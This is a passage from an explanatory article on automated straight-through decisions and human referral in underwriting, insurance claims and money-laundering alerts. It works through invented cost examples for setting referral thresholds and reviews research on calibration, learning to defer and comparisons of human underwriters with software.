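# Straight-through automated decisions with human referral in underwriting, claims and fraud alerts

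## What a straight-through decision is and what happens to the other cases

Banks and insurers make very large numbers of small, similar decisions, such as whether to lend, pay a claim or investigate an unusual transfer. In much of this work, software now makes the easy decisions and people handle the rest. A straight-through decision is one that software completes without a person looking at the individual case. A referral sends a case to a person because the firm does not let the software decide it alone. That person is an underwriter in lending, an adjuster in insurance, and an analyst in a bank's financial-crime department.

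Firms automate decisions on clear cases to save money and time, and to keep skilled staff for cases that need judgement. This works only if the firm can tell in advance which cases are clear, because a bad case that looks clear gets the least attention.

### Origins

The phrase "straight-through" comes from securities trading. In the 1990s, a trade took days to complete after buyer and seller agreed on it. Staff passed the details along mostly by phone and fax, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Straight-through processing was the industry's name for getting rid of those steps. The *CPMI Glossary*, which a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements maintains, defines it as automated end-to-end processing of trades or payments “without the need for re-keying or reformatting data”.

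The SEC (2004), the US securities regulator, cites a 2002 industry charter under which staff were to process only exceptions by hand. It also reports that about 700,000 trades a day went through Omgeo, the main confirmation service, in the first half of 2003. Customers had affirmed 88.5% of them by two days after the trade, and brokers generally settled the rest manually.

An exception in settlement is usually a mismatch between records, and someone can find out within days which record is right. Lenders, insurers and financial-crime departments applied the same division of labour to harder questions, where the software estimates something not yet on record, such as whether a borrower will repay.

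Mortgage lenders took that step in the mid-1990s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, describe a system that the lender Countrywide rolled out in 1993, whose developers based its rules on watching expert underwriters work. Freddie Mac, one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from US lenders, piloted its own system, Loan Prospector, in 1994 and released it in 1995. Loan Prospector used statistical models of the borrower's credit, capacity to pay and collateral, and the whole process took a few minutes, according to ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector® Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002). For most ordinary loans it returned either "accept" or "caution". A loan marked "caution" could still qualify, but only after a person underwrote it.

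Fannie Mae, the other big buyer of loans, put Desktop Underwriter into production in June 1995. McDonald (1997), in *Desktop Underwriter*, says the company aimed to cut mortgage processing from eight weeks to five days. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that automated underwriting in fact saved about four days. The software's rules mattered much more than its speed because they affected how much people could borrow. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, while Loan Prospector brought in new statistical rules. Lenders tended to choose between them based on which company already bought their loans, which allowed Johnson and Tzur-Ilan to make a fair comparison. Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector increased their lending at high multiples of income by about 10% relative to the others. By 2023 the two companies' systems handled around two-thirds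 of new US mortgages.

Insurers had their own practice of fast-track claims handling, which means settling small, simple claims with fewer checks than large ones. Software can handle such claims all the way through payment. Lemonade, a US insurer that began with home and renters' policies, said it had set a record in December 2016 by paying a claim for a stolen $979 parka in three seconds. According to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Boasts Claims Settlement Speed Record, AI Jim Answers Questions* (2017), the company's claims bot compared the claim with the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim and sent payment instructions to the bank. This is the company's account of one showcase claim, so it illustrates the sequence but doesn't show how often the bot was right.

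FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) traces monitoring for money laundering to the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 US statute that requires financial institutions to keep records and file reports. These include the suspicious activity report (SAR), which institutions use to tell the authorities about suspected crime. The simplest way to find reportable activity is for an employee to read a regular list of, say, cash transactions above $10,000. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, large banks typically use software instead, which applies many such rules at once and in some cases compares each customer with a peer group or with the customer's own past activity.

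### Three cases from arrival to outcome

The three cases below are invented, and so are their numbers.

A woman applies online for a $12,000 loan. The lender's software checks that the form is complete, fetches her credit file and calculates a score, a number reflecting how often similar applicants have repaid. The software approves the loan if the score is 70 or above and refuses it if the score is below 40. Lenders set these thresholds by weighing the cost of each kind of mistake. Scores between the thresholds fall in the referral band. She scores 61, so her application goes to an underwriter, who sees that she changed jobs two months ago, asks for a payslip and approves the loan.

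Rules can override the score. If she had scored 85 but given a date of birth that did not match her credit file, a rule would still have sent her application to the underwriter. Such rules are older than the models. According to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), any major negative in manual mortgage underwriting often meant a “knock-out”. Statistical systems let strengths elsewhere in the file make up for a weakness. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 report that Loan Prospector accepted borrowers whose debt payments were as much as 72% of income. The score can also direct human attention without deciding the outcome. According to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Freddie Mac asked lenders in July 1995 to add credit-bureau scores to their usual review and to scrutinize applicants with poor scores most closely.

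A driver scrapes his car's bumper on a gatepost and sends his insurer photographs and a garage's estimate of $1,400. The software confirms that his policy was in force and covers the damage, compares the photographs with the estimate, and calculates a fraud score, which is higher for more suspicious claims. The score is low and the amount is under this insurer's $2,500 limit for paying without an adjuster, so the insurer pays the same afternoon. If the driver had also mentioned a sore neck, a rule for injuries would have referred the claim to a person, whatever its score.

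The number of real car claims that end this way is harder to establish. Mondaq (2022) reports that 70% of private car insurers surveyed by US state insurance regulators said they used AI or machine learning in claims. That figure counts any use, including tools that only help an adjuster, so it does not measure how many claims software pays alone.

A money-laundering alert starts without an application. For example, a customer who normally receives a monthly salary of $4,000 receives $180,000. A monitoring rule raises an alert, which is a flag on a transaction or customer that may need investigation. An analyst opens it, finds that the customer has sold a flat, and closes it. The alert was a false positive, meaning that the system flagged a harmless case. The FFIEC gives property sales, inheritances and gifts as ordinary reasons for an account to look unusual.

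If the analyst had found no such explanation, her findings would have gone to a final decision maker, either one person or a committee, with authority to file a SAR. The bank then has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The FFIEC states that this period begins when someone has reviewed the activity and concluded that it is suspicious, not when it is flagged. An alert can therefore sit in a backlog for longer than the bank's own rules allow before the filing period starts, although examiners expect the review within a reasonable time.

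A bank can also give each alert a second score before an analyst sees it. In automatic closure, software closes the lowest-scoring alerts without human review. In a milder version, called hibernation, the software sets these alerts aside and revives them only if there is new activity.

Long before that point, the monitoring rules have let most transactions pass without an alert. The FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day. People who split their deposits to stay just under the reporting limit would never trigger it. Their deposits are missed cases, the term for bad loans, false claims or suspicious transactions that pass without review.

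### A thousand applications

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. If it granted them all, 900 borrowers would repay and 100 would default. These figures are again invented, and have to be, because no lender can observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

| Route | Applications | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 600 | 588 repay | 12 default |
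| Referral, underwriter approves | 230 | 215 repay | 15 default |
| Referral, underwriter refuses | 70 | 33 would have defaulted | 37 would have repaid |
| Automatic refusal | 100 | 40 would have defaulted | 60 would have repaid |
| Total | 1,000 | 876 | 124 |

The straight-through rate is the share of cases that software decides alone. Software decided 700 of the 1,000 applications, so the rate is 70%. A lender that counts only automatic approvals would report 60% (600 of 1,000), and one that measures the automatic share of its approvals would report 72% (600 of 830). All three figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret without their denominators.

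The 12 defaults in the top row are the missed cases. The false positives are the 252 people among the 300 referrals who would have repaid. The underwriters approved 215 of them and turned away the other 37, and they stopped 33 of the 48 bad loans among the referrals. Whether this justified the underwriters' salaries depends on how much a default costs and how much a good loan earns. Most of the people in the bottom group, whom the software refused, would also have repaid, but the lender is still better off refusing them all if one default costs more than one and a half times the profit on a good loan.

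The lender will eventually see 27 of its 124 wrong outcomes, the defaults on loans it made, but none of the 97 good borrowers it refused. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because outcomes are known only for the cases that an earlier decision allowed to proceed. Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, a set of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. A lender that judges its system by defaults alone will overrate it and will never learn from its own figures that it refuses too many people.

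The table also applies to claims if "repaying" is replaced with "valid" and "defaulting" with "false". For alerts, automatic closure replaces automatic approval, and there is no equivalent of automatic refusal because no one is accused automatically in this design.

### Approving, refusing and closing automatically

Approving clear cases, refusing or denying cases, and closing alerts are separate designs for automated decisions. A firm can adopt one without the others, and mistakes in each affect different people.

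An approve-only system either approves a case or refers it to a person. Loan Prospector worked this way for ordinary loans, and an early Lemonade blog post described the company's claims bot similarly. The algorithms helped decide only whether to handle a claim automatically, and the bot would then either pay it or bring in a human. When such a system wrongly approves a case, the firm loses first, through a bad loan or a false claim, though a borrower who cannot keep up the payments also suffers. A bad loan becomes apparent within months or years, but a false claim may never be discovered because nobody has much reason to reopen a paid claim.

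The effects can also reach people who never applied. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that house prices rose by a further 1.8% over three years where the market share of Loan Prospector's early adopters was one standard deviation higher. They attribute this to many lenders having loosened their standards together by adopting the same rules.

When an automatic refusal is wrong, the customer bears the mistake. She learns of the refusal quickly but may have no way of telling that it was wrong, and the firm finds out only if she complains or appeals. This is why insurers are keen to deny that they refuse claims automatically. In May 2021, after criticism of a tweet about “non-verbal cues” in customers' claim videos, Lemonade (2021) said that it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would, and that human investigators review the claims its facial recognition software flags. A spokesperson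 told Fortune (2021) that the company had been wrong to use the original wording. But in another statement, which Mind Matters (2021) quotes, the company acknowledged that its chatbot could reject a claim “based on rules”. A denial under a fixed rule that no person reviews is still a straight-through denial, even if the software uses no machine learning.

A referral can also become a refusal without any change to the software. In the 1990s, some lenders told the trade press that they underwrote by hand every application the system had not accepted. A lender that declined the "caution" cases without reviewing them would have turned an approve-only system into one that refuses automatically. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that processing times fell most for denied applications, which is compatible with some lenders having done this. Anyone judging such a workflow needs to know what staff do with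 referrals as well as what the software may decide.

When a system wrongly closes an alert, most of the harm falls on the victims of the fraud or trafficking behind the money. The bank suffers only if an authority later finds fault with its controls. Nobody is likely to complain in the meantime, because the launderer benefits from the mistake and outsiders cannot easily tell which activity the bank reported, since it is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a SAR. The mistake may surface years later, for example when a grand jury subpoena leads the bank to review the customer's account, as the FFIEC expects, or it may never surface. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, so a single miss does not prove that a threshold was wrong.

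A bank that wants to know sooner has to use below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of the cases that scored too low for anyone to see. It would naturally compare the software's decisions with those of its own analysts, but it may not have the analysts' reasons on file. In October 2025, US regulators, including the NCUA (2025), issued new answers to common questions about SARs. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* summarises one answer as saying that neither the Bank Secrecy Act nor its regulations require an institution to document a decision not to file. A bank that stops documenting these decisions saves its analysts some writing but loses part of the evidence it could later use to check the cases its software closed.

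## Setting the score at which a case goes to a person

In the table of 1,000 loan applications, underwriters stopped 33 of the 48 bad loans among their 300 referrals and turned away 37 good borrowers. Whether the reviews were worth paying for depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a default costs the lender $4,000, a good loan earns $400 and a review costs $40. (All the lending and claims figures in this section are invented.) The 300 reviews then cost $12,000, the 15 missed defaults cost $60,000 and the 37 lost customers cost $14,800, for a total of $86,800. Refusing all 300 without review would have cost $100,800, and approving them all would have cost $192,000. Review was the cheapest option, but four more missed defaults would have made refusing them all cheaper.

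A lender can make the same comparison for a single application before anyone opens it. The thresholds follow from that comparison.

### Deriving the referral band from costs

Let p be the chance that a case is bad, L the loss from approving a bad case, m the margin lost by refusing a good one and c the cost of a review. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let s be the share of bad cases that the reviewer catches and t the share of good cases that she passes. The expected cost of each option is:

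- automatic approval: pL
- automatic refusal: (1 − p)m
- review: c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)(1 − t)m

The cost of review includes the reviewer's time, the bad cases she lets through and the good ones she turns away. Automatic approval is cheaper than review when

p < (c + (1 − t)m) / (sL + (1 − t)m)

and automatic refusal is cheaper than review when

p > (tm − c) / (tm + (1 − s)L).

The referral band lies between these two thresholds. Automatic approval is now at the low end because a high p means a risky applicant, whereas a high score in the earlier loan example meant a good one.

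With the costs above and a reviewer who catches 60% of bad cases and passes 90% of good ones, the band runs from about 3.3% to 16.3%. An applicant with an 8% chance of default falls inside it. On average, approving her costs $320, refusing her costs $368 and reviewing her costs about $205. The table shows how the band changes with the reviewer.

| Bad cases caught (s) | Good cases passed (t) | Approve automatically below | Refuse automatically above |
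|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.2% | 42.1% |
| 60% | 90% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| 30% | 90% | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 90% | 9.1% | 9.1% (no referrals) |

The table shows that the weaker the reviewers are, the fewer cases are worth referring to them. If an applicant has a 25% chance of default, refusing the loan without a review costs the lender $300 on average. Referring the case to a perfect reviewer would cost $40, but with a reviewer who misses 40% of bad loans the average cost is $470, so the lender does better to refuse without a review. At the bottom of the table, the reviewer's decisions are so close to chance that no case is worth referring, and the lender approves applicants whose chance of default is below 9.1% and refuses those above it.

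Much of the harm from weak review falls on applicants. The lender refuses everyone with a 25% chance of default because its underwriters can't tell which of them would repay, although three in four would. The formula counts only the lender's money. If the lender set the cost of a wrongful refusal at $1,200 instead of $400, to reflect the harm to the applicant, the refusal threshold would rise from 16.3% to 38.8%. Choosing m is therefore partly a decision about how much the applicant's interests count.

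A firm that never refuses automatically needs only the lower threshold, and this is true of most of the claims and alert designs described earlier. For an insurer, m becomes the cost of denying a valid claim, such as the cost of a dispute or a lost customer.

Managers sometimes judge reviewers by accuracy instead of cost, which is the wrong measure when one kind of mistake costs ten times as much as the other. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that referral raises the number of correct decisions only if reviewers are right more often than the software on the cases they receive. In their test, which used simulated reviewers and a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day, reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time before referral improved accuracy. Judged by accuracy, the lender should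 not refer the applicant with an 8% risk, because approving everyone like her is right 92% of the time and the reviewer is right only about 88% of the time. But the reviewer's mistakes are mostly refusals costing $400 each, and the reviewer prevents some defaults costing $4,000 each, so referral still saves about $115 per case.

The formula assumes that a reviewer is available for every case in the band. Yu and colleagues show that a firm with too few reviewers should refer the cases with the largest expected saving. A review saves this lender about $142 at a 9.1% risk but only $5 at 3.5%, so the lender should drop cases at the edges of the band first. A firm that sets its referral scores to fit the staff it has (see the section on money-laundering alerts) should at least know how much expected saving it loses with each case it drops.

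### Low confidence and high risk

Many systems refer the cases about which the software is least confident. That rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 published an analysis of what statisticians call the reject option. Under Chow's rule, a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) gives its most probable answer only if the probability is high enough. Otherwise it "rejects" the case, meaning that it leaves the case undecided, not that it refuses an applicant.

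*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses Chow's rule as a band of probabilities when there are two possible outcomes. If leaving a case undecided costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the software decides when the chance of a bad outcome is below 20% or above 80%, and leaves the cases in between undecided. The lender's formula gives the same band, centred on 50%, where the software is least confident, if the reviewer is perfect and both kinds of mistake cost the same. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's single threshold to unequal costs, which require two thresholds.

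When errors have unequal costs, the least confident predictions are not necessarily the riskiest, so a lender that referred them would send its underwriters the wrong applicants. A 50% chance of default is the most uncertain prediction possible, but the lender should refuse that applicant automatically because its referral band ends at 16.3%. The applicant with an 8% risk should see an underwriter, even though the model is fairly confident that she will repay. In the salmon study, Yu and colleagues weighted a missed dangerously warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. With a perfect reviewer, a day classified as safe should then be reviewed if the chance of error exceeded 1%, and a day classified as dangerous only if it exceeded 33%.

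### Calibration

All these thresholds are probabilities, so the score has to be one too. A score is calibrated if, among the cases it puts at 3%, about 3% turn out to be bad. A score can rank applicants perfectly without being calibrated. If the true risk is always double the score, the ranking is unaffected, but the lender automatically approves applicants scored at 3% whose real risk is 6%. These applicants cost the lender $240 each on average, and a review would have reduced that to about $174.

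Developers most often report how well a model ranks cases, usually as the "area under the curve", which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork. Yu and colleagues found that this figure can be misleading. They built a second model to estimate when their river model was wrong, and it ranked errors slightly better than the river model's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869). But using it to choose cases for review produced a larger loss (0.567 review units a day against 0.416 for Chow's rule) and sent 44% of days to reviewers instead of 31%. The second model had to sort days to either side of a 1% threshold after training on 1,195 days, only about 100 of which contained errors. A lender with a threshold near 3% faces the same difficulty if few of its past loans went bad.

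Developers can usually improve calibration without rebuilding the model. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts raw scores into observed rates. The conversion need not be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether a case's true probability is 88% or 96%. A lender with the band above should therefore check its score most carefully around 3.3% and 16.3%.

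*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It describes an alternative that sets the two thresholds directly, choosing the pair that would have produced the lowest total cost on past cases. This avoids treating the score as a probability, but it still requires the outcomes of those cases. Because of selective labels, a lender that begins refusing people at 16.3% has no outcomes just above that point, so it cannot check either the score or the threshold there.

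### Amount limits and hard rules

The threshold should vary with the loss L in each case. For an insurer whose adjusters never deny a valid claim (t = 1), the lower threshold simplifies to c/(sL). If a review costs $40 and catches 60% of false claims, a $1,000 claim is worth reviewing when the chance that it is false exceeds 6.7%. For a $10,000 claim, the threshold is 0.67%. Few fraud scores can reliably separate a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk, so it makes sense to send every large claim to an adjuster and use the score only for small ones. An amount limit is a crude version of the cost formula, but it also caps what the firm can lose on any one claim if the score is badly wrong.

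Hard rules cover facts that the probability does not capture. In the earlier example of the mismatched date of birth, the credit file may belong to someone else, so a low risk estimate may describe the wrong person. No score threshold would catch that, nor would it catch a claim on a policy that had lapsed, where the issue is whether the insurer owes anything.

As a related safeguard for unfamiliar cases, Yu and colleagues added a check that measures how far each case lies from the training data. If a case lies farther out than 95% of the training cases did, the system treats the chance of error as at least 50%, which normally sends the case to a person. When they applied the river model to ten other measuring stations, the check flagged every day of data. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but that result assumes perfect reviewers with unlimited time.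 A lender using such a check in a new market might find that all its applications there go to underwriters, creating a long queue. The check would show that the scores are unreliable in that market, but not which applicants most need attention.

### Learning to defer

The formula uses one s and one t for every case, although a reviewer may be good at some cases and poor at others. Suppose two applicants have the same score and an 8% risk. One is self-employed, and an underwriter who reads her accounts would catch 90% of the bad loans among people like her. The other has almost no financial history, so the underwriter would have no more information than the software had and would catch only 20%. Approving either applicant automatically costs $320 on average. Reviewing the first costs about $109, but reviewing the second costs $333, so the lender should approve the second without a review.

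In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a method they called learning to defer, which Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) describe in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Developers train two models together, one to decide cases and one to choose whether each case goes to the first model or to a person. Training minimises the sum of the first model's errors on the cases it keeps, the person's errors on the cases referred, and a fixed penalty for each referral. The first model can therefore specialise in the cases it keeps, without having to be accurate on the rest.

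Leitão and colleagues doubt that a fraud department could use the method. It needs a human decision on every training case, but fraud analysts may see only 5% of transactions, and those are the hardest. Guessing the missing decisions from the available ones fails because an analyst's decisions on hard cases reveal little about how she would handle easy ones. The specialisation is also a weakness, because if analysts are off sick, the software has to decide the cases that its training neglected. Selective labels are also an obstacle, because training requires knowing who was right. These objections seem right to me for any firm that already refers cases by score, because its records come from the system it wants to improve.

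### Tests with simulated fraud analysts

Testing these methods requires a record of many analysts' decisions on the same cases, and no public dataset of that kind existed for financial fraud. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) therefore created 50 synthetic analysts, starting from a million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Each analyst's decision was the correct answer, flipped with a probability that depended on the details of the application and sometimes on the fraud model's score. Some analysts relied heavily on the score, some considered only a few details, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

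The researchers compared ways of dividing the work in 300 scenarios, varying the batch size, the share of cases people could review, the number of absent analysts and the mix of analysts. The simplest method declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random until they had no time left, and accepted the rest. Two others predicted each analyst's mistakes and matched cases to people accordingly.

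With a mixed team of analysts, the simplest method did best every time. The researchers scored each method by its errors, counting one missed fraud as heavily as about 19 wrongly declined applications, so a lower score is better. Software alone scored 918, the simple method between 746 and 768, and the elaborate methods between 765 and 790. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little fraud for the software to learn how each analyst handled it. The better elaborate method did best when the whole team consisted of analysts with one dominant habit, such as following the score, whose mistakes were easier to predict. The gain over software alone is weak evidence of what real departments would gain, because the researchers decided how good the analysts were.

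Modelling the reviewers did better in a second simulation. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called DeCCaF, which partly meets the earlier objection because it needs only one analyst's decision per case. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, seeking the lowest expected cost within each analyst's workload limit. The best analyst cannot take every case, so her time should go to the cases her colleagues would handle worst.

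Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine synthetic analysts in six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of the two mistakes. It cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, roughly its advantage over a rival method that models each analyst separately. It did significantly better than that rival in five scenarios. In the sixth, which had the lower alert rate and the lowest cost for wrongly declining an applicant, it did no better than assigning cases at random. When that cost was lowest, the software's ranking of when analysts would be right was worse than chance at both alert rates.

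The two simulations are compatible. In the DeCCaF test, the software and the nine analysts each had to take about a tenth of the alerts, and the comparison left out the earlier study's winning rule, a simple one that sends people the next-highest scores. DeCCaF may be good at sharing out alerts among analysts without being better at choosing which cases people see. The salmon study also gives reason for caution, because two learning-to-defer methods cost 1.048 and 1.310 review units a day, more than twice as much as Chow's rule and also more than a fully automatic system with a sensible threshold (0.596). But Yu and colleagues had adapted those methods to a fixed model, so the result does not count against the original versions.

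### Real reviewers

Unlike a bank, both fraud simulations also had the correct answer for every case, including declined applications. Later work deals with some of this missing information. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns its referral rule while operating, from human answers that arrive late and only for the cases it refers. The reviewers in such tests are often still partly artificial. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used real people's labels for photographs, but sorted them into three groups, treated each group as one expert and added errors to make the experts differ.

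The mix of cases that live reviewers receive can change how they judge. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. A learning-to-defer system had referred all the images to humans. Some participants received an even mix, and others received mostly one type. Those with the lopsided mix were less accurate on the more common type, whichever type that was. An exploratory analysis suggests that they expected a more even split and began to doubt their own correct answers.

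Galaxy images are very different from loan files, and these participants were not professionals. Still, a referral band from 3.3% to 16.3% produces a queue in which a large majority of applicants would repay. If underwriters react as the participants did, they will turn away more good applicants. A fall in t from 90% to 80% would narrow the band to between 4.8% and 14.6%. Pesenti and colleagues also describe an older finding, from airport-security simulations and breast-cancer screening, that people overlook things they rarely see, which would lower s instead. Either way, changing the thresholds changes the queue and may change the reviewers' accuracy, which the firm used to calculate the thresholds.

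A firm therefore has to measure s and t on its own staff, and measure them again after moving a threshold. The DeCCaF paper suggests regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, both for this measurement and for fairness to the analysts. A system that sends the hardest cases to the best analyst will make her error rate look worse than her colleagues'.

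## Approving loans automatically and sending the rest to underwriters

The width of the referral band depends on how many bad loans underwriters catch and how many good ones they pass. Studies comparing people against software on real loans have had mixed results. What an underwriter can add depends partly on what the software has already checked.

### From application to payout

A lender's software usually starts by checking the applicant's identity and looking for signs of fraud, because the lender can't rely on the rest of the file if the applicant is an impostor. The software compares her name, address and date of birth with outside records. One sign of fraud it looks for is loan stacking, which means taking out several loans at once before any of the lenders can see the other loans.

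The software then fetches her credit-bureau file, which lists her debts and how she has repaid them, and tries to confirm her income from payroll or bank records. Some lenders collect far more data. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang Province whose model uses over 20,000 variables, from sources including the central bank's credit registry, purchased data and records of personal spending. If the software can't confirm something important, it requests documents from the applicant or refers the case to an underwriter.

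Applications are then checked against policy rules, such as a limit on the size of a car loan relative to the car's value. An application that passes them gets a score, which helps to set the interest rate.

The interest rate affects whom the lender can approve. In the earlier invented example, a good loan earned the lender $400 and its referral band ran from 3.3% to 16.3%. If a cap on interest rates cut that margin to $200, the band would run from 2.5% to 7.9%, and the lender would automatically refuse many applicants its underwriters used to review. The Zhejiang lender had let software make all its decisions since 2021, but a regulatory cap on interest rates kept the company from charging risky borrowers enough to cover their risk. The model rejected so many applicants that in mid-2023 the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

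After pricing, the software approves, refuses or refers the application. If it refuses, the lender has legal duties to notify the applicant (see the section on notice and reasons). An approval is often conditional, because a person or another system still has to check the documents. If a payslip shows less income than the applicant claimed, an automatic approval can become a referral just before the lender pays out.

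### What "refer" requires of a mortgage lender

US mortgage lenders usually use underwriting software written by another company. One such system, Desktop Underwriter, assesses whether a loan is an acceptable risk for Fannie Mae to buy. According to *Module 2*, a training guide to the system, the lender must still confirm the borrower's information, keep the supporting documents and decide whether to approve or decline, so an "approve" recommendation is not a straight-through decision by itself.

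The system's recommendations fall into four groups, which Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, its rulebook for lenders, lists as follows:

- "Approve/Eligible": the risk is acceptable and Fannie Mae can buy the loan.
- "Approve/Ineligible": the risk is acceptable, but the loan breaks another of Fannie Mae's rules.
- "Refer with Caution": the risk is too high for approval through the software.
- "Out of Scope": the software cannot assess this kind of loan.

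Fannie Mae says a loan marked "Refer with Caution" carries a greater risk of serious delinquency than an approved one. If the data were accurate, the lender cannot sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a Desktop Underwriter loan, but it can correct any errors and run the application again. This can tempt lenders to adjust the figures until the recommendation changes, so the software warns of an unusually high number of resubmissions, although Fannie Mae says these warnings do not affect the recommendation.

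If the data are correct, the lender can either underwrite the loan manually or decline it, so a "refer" result does not guarantee the applicant a human review.

Freddie Mac's current system, Loan Product Advisor, works in much the same way. According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, a consumer website's summary, an "Accept" relieves the lender of some liability. To approve a loan marked "Caution", the underwriter has to find the borrower's credit reputation, capacity to repay and collateral acceptable, both individually and together, and explain in writing which strengths offset the weaknesses. This takes much longer than accepting the software's approval and leaves the lender with more of the liability. Both give lenders a reason to decline even referred applicants who would probably repay.

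### A lender that reports 91% automation

Upstart, a US company that arranges personal, car and home loans for banks and investors, reports every quarter what share of its loans were fully automated. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) puts that share at 91% for the first half of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier.

Upstart's 91% figure is the fully automated share of loans made, not of applications. Upstart also reports that about 19% of genuine requests for an interest rate led to a loan. Together these figures imply that of every 100 people who asked for a rate, about 17 received a fully automated loan, 2 received a loan that involved Upstart's staff, and 81 received no loan. Those 81 presumably include people the software refused, people who declined an offer and people who gave up while looking for a document. Readers cannot tell from the 91% figure how many refusals a person reviewed.

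"Fully automated" also means different things for different products. For personal loans it covers everything from the first request to paying out the money. For car loans and home-equity credit lines it covers only the steps up to approval, because local rules and outside parties may require human action before funding. The term also excludes only work by Upstart's own staff, so a loan can count as fully automated even if people elsewhere worked on it. Even by this generous definition, just over a quarter of home loans were fully automated in early 2026, according to Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The high overall rate depends on the mix of products, so it is a poor target for a mortgage lender.

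A high automated share doesn't show that a lender is making good loans. Upstart expects its personal loans made from spring 2023 to early 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, to earn less than their target returns, while other recent loans are on course to meet them. It attributes the improvement to more cautious underwriting, a steadier economy and better models. Judging whether the automation works would require knowing what human underwriters would have done with the same applications.

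### People and software in car lending

In 2013, a large US car lender introduced an automated system and randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the software or a human underwriter. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the software's loans were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often.

These are relative differences, and Jansen and colleagues give the underlying figures in slides from 2021. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced roughly 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software charged 0.44 points more interest, and the default rate on its loans was 1.6 points lower. Together, these figures imply that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so these were risky borrowers and the results may not apply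 to safer ones.

Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender competes with others for each loan a dealership offers. For high-risk borrowers, it required an exception and a higher interest rate if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win business could offer a lower rate on a loan just below that limit. On such loans, the underwriters undercut the software's rates by an additional 0.27 percentage points, and the borrowers they accepted were riskier. After three years, the default rate on these loans was 8 points lower for the software than for the underwriters. The difference in profit was 7.5 points, almost three times the average difference.

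The other part of the gap depended on the type of loan. The underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans, but their results deteriorated as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed fairly stable. If this held everywhere, lenders that automate the easy cases and give the hard ones to people would have the division of labour backwards.

There are two reasons not to go that far. Jansen and colleagues defined a complex loan as one for which they expected large errors in predicting default from the available data. An underwriter has no particular advantage in combining the same data, but she might have one if she could obtain a document or explanation that the software lacked. The experiment also compared two separate processes, so it did not test underwriters who start from the software's recommendation and receive only the cases it refers.

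The profit figures are also per loan made rather than per application received. An underwriter who offers lower rates may make more loans but earn less on each, so a higher profit per loan does not show which group earned more in total. The random assignment makes it possible to compare total profit, and a lender deciding whether to replace its underwriters should ask for that figure.

Liu reached a similar result with more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu found that a machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers, partly because the officers used fewer facts, combined them too simply and gave too much weight to the most striking ones. Yet Khoei points out that car lenders still vary widely in how much they automate. She tries to explain this by examining how automated systems performed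 during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the data behind their decisions became much less certain.

### Letting lenders adjust the recommendation

A person who can see the software's recommendation has a different task: recognising when it is wrong. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used a service called Credit2B, whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

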